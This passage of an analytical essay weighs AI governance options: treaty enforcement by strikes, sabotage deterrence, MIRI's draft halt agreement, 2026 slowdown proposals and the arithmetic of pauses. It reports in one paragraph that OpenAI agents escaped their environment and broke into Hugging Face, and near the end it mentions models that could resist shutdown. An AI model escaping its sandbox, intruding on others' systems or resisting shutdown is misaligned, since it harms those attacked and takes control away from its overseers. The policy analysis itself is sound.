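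Because of the last difference, the baseline risk matters here, although it didn't matter for an act with no chance of success. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that a country defies the treaty and provokes a strike, and a 10 percent chance that a strike leads to nuclear war, the risk of war is 0.1 percent a year, or about 5 percent over 50 years. Suppose nuclear war is as bad as extinction, although it would probably leave survivors. Someone who thinks the treaty would cut the risk from AI from 90 to 45 percent should easily accept the risk of war, but someone who puts the baseline at 5 percent would gain almost nothing from the treaty, even if it removed the risk from AI completely.

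The policy becomes much more dangerous if other countries don't believe the threat. If defiance were five times as likely, the risk of war over 50 years would rise to about 22 percent. Someone who puts the baseline risk of AI catastrophe at 20 percent should then reject even a perfectly effective treaty enforced this way.

This is why Yudkowsky insists on plain language. He cites one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he misread Britain's polite diplomatic warnings, and says Saddam Hussein is thought to have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990. But Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence five months before the invasion, after giving way over Czechoslovakia in 1938. Critics can therefore argue that even a clear threat may fail if the country making it has a record of backing down.

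The record on nuclear weapons is mixed too. Yudkowsky points out that countries slowed the spread of these weapons without the world dictatorship that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought necessary. Yet they did not stop North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006. The United States had considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994, but it feared a war that could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and negotiated instead. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq didn't retaliate directly, but it then put far more money and people into a secret weapons programme. A strike on a data centre could likewise drive AI research into places that are harder to find.

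The legality of such a strike is also debatable. The United Nations Charter allows countries to use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, which a single veto can block. A country that never signed the treaty could reasonably see the strike as an attack by a hostile alliance. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states reliably provide it. The commenter argued that Parliament's use of force in the English Civil War was legitimate because it upheld rules that the king was breaking. Because states may break known rules, a treaty would need some way to restrain its own enforcers.

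### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect states to threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state seemed close to a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would fear being dominated if it succeeded and being killed if it lost control of the AI. They would therefore sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to gain such a monopoly.

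Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals already deter each other's AI projects with the threat of sabotage, because data centres are easy to attack. They want to make this deterrence more stable, for example by clarifying which actions would provoke which responses and by building data centres far from cities. If rivals will consider sabotage anyway, everyone is probably safer knowing in advance what would provoke it.

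An important weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is timing. A country retaliates for a nuclear attack after it has unmistakably happened, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the dangerous system existed, relying on its own estimate of the rival's progress. Such estimates can be very wrong, as they were in the late 1950s, when fears of a "missile gap" led many Americans to overestimate the Soviet missile force. There is also no agreed point at which ordinary commercial development becomes a bid for domination. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its project, protect it with air defences or finish it faster.

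This kind of deterrence requires only that governments fear a rival's dominance, whereas an enforced ban requires them to believe that AI could cause extinction. Deterrence might therefore restrain leaders whom no warning about misalignment would persuade. But a government with that fear would have as much reason to attack a careful project as a reckless one, and more if the careful project was ahead.

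## Slower, cooperative options and which choice is the gamble

Governments that fear each other's AI projects could agree to limit them instead of threatening sabotage. Anyone considering a desperate gamble has to take that possibility seriously, because premise 3 requires the gamble to beat every available option, not just the default. By late 2026 the alternatives ranged from an enforced worldwide halt to a two-week delay between successive models.

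### The draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a detailed plan for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit AI training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

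The plan focuses on chips because they are easier to control than ideas. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones as they were made. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at half their top speed would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

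Better algorithms would make these limits less effective. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the lower limit could match what a run at the upper limit achieves today in a little over four years. The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. The MIRI researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and intelligence gathering.

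The halt would have no fixed end and might last decades. The conditions for lifting it could include a field of alignment research with years of successes, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments could add other conditions, such as ones about unemployment. The MIRI researchers think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to rely on one when nobody knows how hard alignment is.

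They admit the plan has serious drawbacks. It would give up the American lead and some of AI's benefits, and inspections could expose secrets. It could also fail. Leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves, which would revive the race-to-win argument during the halt.

### Proposals to slow down in 2026

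Proposals from inside the AI companies in 2026 were much milder. In July, 1,224 employees of the leading companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The vagueness probably made it easier for people with very different estimates of the risk to sign the same letter, but it left open who would decide when to slow down.

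The question became more urgent that summer, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

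Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September and outlined legislation in November. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would also pace the development of the most advanced models and impose a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

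Critics attacked the plan from both sides. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the voluntary wait is almost worthless, because if six more generations of models lead to a system that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days postpone the disaster by only 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down slightly when he should stop the car.

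By the same arithmetic, the waits Amodei wants from legislation would add 12 to 18 months. That is long enough for some safety research, and researchers could use each wait to study the new model. But 18 months would probably not be enough if alignment takes decades, as the MIRI researchers fear it might.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on these limits and have adequate safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied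 within days that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought such a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A company could then stay within the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

### Whether governments could agree

Amodei supports a slowdown but calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". The evidence for the first half of that judgement is mixed.

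Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge what people do with them. Rendall and colleagues note that AI itself is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, so the draft agreement would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access. In July the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of development.

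Efforts to inspect companies from the inside have made some progress. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR reported the next month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. But Anthropic invited METR in, and an American company would find it much harder to admit inspectors working for China.

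The American government has shown that it can restrict advanced AI quickly. In 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of another, according to Fortune. These measures limited access to finished models, whereas a halt would have to prevent models from being trained. President Trump has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord recommends outside evaluators across the industry. Yet he still describes AI as a contest: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers elsewhere showed no consensus in their reactions to Amodei's September call.

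The public is more sympathetic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. But people give up nothing by agreeing with a statement in a poll, and voters might feel differently about a halt that lowered the value of their pensions or seemed to help China.

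None of this makes a worldwide halt likely soon. The MIRI researchers say the political will for one does not exist, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The hotline and the outside evaluators are modest steps of that kind. They make it harder to argue that an agreement has practically no chance, and a cooperative plan can be a better choice than a long shot even if it is unlikely to succeed.

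Suppose the default offers a 5 percent chance of a good outcome and a desperate plan offers 10 percent. An effective agreement would offer 50 percent, and a failed attempt to reach one would leave the default in place. If a is the chance of reaching an agreement, pursuing it is better than the desperate plan when

0.5a + 0.05(1 − a) > 0.1

which is true if a is above about 11 percent. If the desperate plan would still be available after negotiations failed, the requirement is lower. Suppose the delay would cut the plan's chance of success from 10 to 8 percent. Negotiating first is then better if the chance of an agreement is above about 5 percent, and if the delay cost nothing, any chance at all would be enough.

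Under these assumptions, a person who puts the chance of an agreement at 1 percent can still prefer the desperate plan. But they have to defend that estimate and should revise it in response to news. Someone who dismissed government action in 2022, for example, had not yet seen the heads of the leading laboratories ask for a slower pace. The 50 percent figure for an effective agreement also needs a defence.

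### How a pause could backfire

Each side calls the other's plan the gamble. The MIRI researchers call it an "irresponsible gamble" to build more capable systems and rely on them to solve alignment. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, complains that people who want AI companies to stop immediately would "gamble everything" on the political process.

Decker was supporting the writer Scott Alexander, who had criticised a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Its supporters want people who think their company is endangering the world to stop work at once and warn the public. Alexander wants to leave room for what he calls "plan C", in which the most safety-minded companies would get as far ahead as possible and pause together just before AI became dangerous. They would then use their lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less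 careful companies caught up. Plan C is his fallback, but *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he says he would most like to see a mutual pause that includes governments.

The main argument for continuing, made in Anthropic's safety policy, is that a pause would hand the lead to someone worse. Decker adds that safety measures are expensive, so companies can afford them only while they are ahead. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The MIRI researchers largely agree that a country halting alone would lose its lead. They estimate that if the United States did so, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if China stopped too, companies elsewhere would probably reach the same point within a couple of years unless the two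 countries enforced the halt globally.

This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that rivals can verify. Like the case for racing, it also carries little weight for someone who expects every present developer to fail at alignment. Decker, by contrast, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he expects a pause to give up a real advantage for little benefit. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.)

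A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If companies keep buying chips while they are barred from training larger models, they can use all of them at once when the pause ends. Suppose the computing power available to a developer grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms make it three times as effective each year. After a two-year pause, the next model could be trained with 144 times as much effective computing power as the last one, with no models in between for researchers to study. The draft agreement would reduce this danger by restricting research into algorithms, and governments could raise its limits gradually at the end. But the chips would still exist, so a country that abandoned the agreement could move quickly. Destroying the chips might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but it would do much more harm to everyone who uses AI safely.

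The authorities enforcing a halt could also abuse their power, since they would track chips, monitor training and keep watch on researchers. The MIRI researchers reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first aligned superintelligence. They suggest limiting the enforcers through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. These are sensible precautions, but governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended. Which danger is greater depends partly on whether the builders could align their superintelligence, since a misaligned one would leave nobody in power.

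Plan C has a similar problem with power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic plans to dominate AI, because in both, the good side tries to get there first. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because every company that considers itself the careful one would speed up.

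It also requires the companies to recognise when to stop. The MIRI researchers point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities. If the companies paused too late, preventing a catastrophe would mean controlling how people use finished models as well as how developers train new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

### Comparing the options

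We can compare the options by how likely each is to end well, what its worst result would be, and whether people could change course afterwards. These criteria are more useful than whether an option is called "cautious", which is weak evidence of how it would turn out.

| Option | A good outcome requires | Worst result it could add | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced halt | Major powers agree and can detect cheating | War over enforcement, or lasting tyranny | Mostly |
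| Waiting periods and limits | Safety research uses the time well | The lead passes to careless rivals | Yes |
| Temporary pause by one company | Rivals or governments respond | A careless rival takes the lead | Yes, if it is short |
| Racing to build it first | A careful actor wins and solves alignment | Earlier extinction, or permanent rule by the winner | Not after losing control |
| Pivotal act | The AI is aligned and its owners give up power | Extinction, war or permanent rule by its owners | Probably not |

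The chance of a good outcome still matters most, since a reversible plan that can't work is no use. But a reversible plan needs a much lower chance of success to be worth trying than an irreversible one, because people can see how others respond and then do something else.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving uses this in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He proposes that a leading company stop capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if its example did not lead others to pause. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than writing rules for a whole industry. Irving admits that conditional promises are difficult because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

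Suppose the world has a 40 percent chance of a good outcome if a careful company stays in the lead, 30 percent if it quits and a careless rival takes the lead, and 60 percent if everyone pauses. Quitting for good is then worthwhile only if the chance that the others follow is above one in three. If the company instead pauses for a few months and resumes if nobody follows, a failed attempt might lower the world's chance of a good outcome only from 40 to 39 percent. With those numbers, the temporary pause is worthwhile if the chance that the others follow is above about 5 percent.

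With a higher baseline risk, even quitting for good can be a reasonable choice. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 5 percent with the careful company in the lead, 4 percent with the careless rival in the lead, and 50 percent if everyone stops. The company should then quit if the chance that the others will follow is above about 2 percent. In this example, near-certain doom strengthens the case for stopping because the company has so little to lose by giving up the lead, although people often use a belief in such doom to defend racing.

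Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. They disagree about who has to prove their case, and Mowshowitz's position is easier to defend when stopping is reversible and failing to stop is not.

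A halt is not fully reversible, though. Some people would die of diseases that AI might have cured in time. A halt could also become hard to lift if officials grew attached to their powers, or if no evidence of safety ever satisfied them. A pause by one company is reversible only while that company can still catch up.

Supporters of continued development can argue that they also proceed in reversible steps, since a developer can test each new model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. That has been true of most models so far. But a developer can't withdraw a model that can resist being shut down or that other people have copied, and no developer can tell in advance which model will be the first it can't withdraw.
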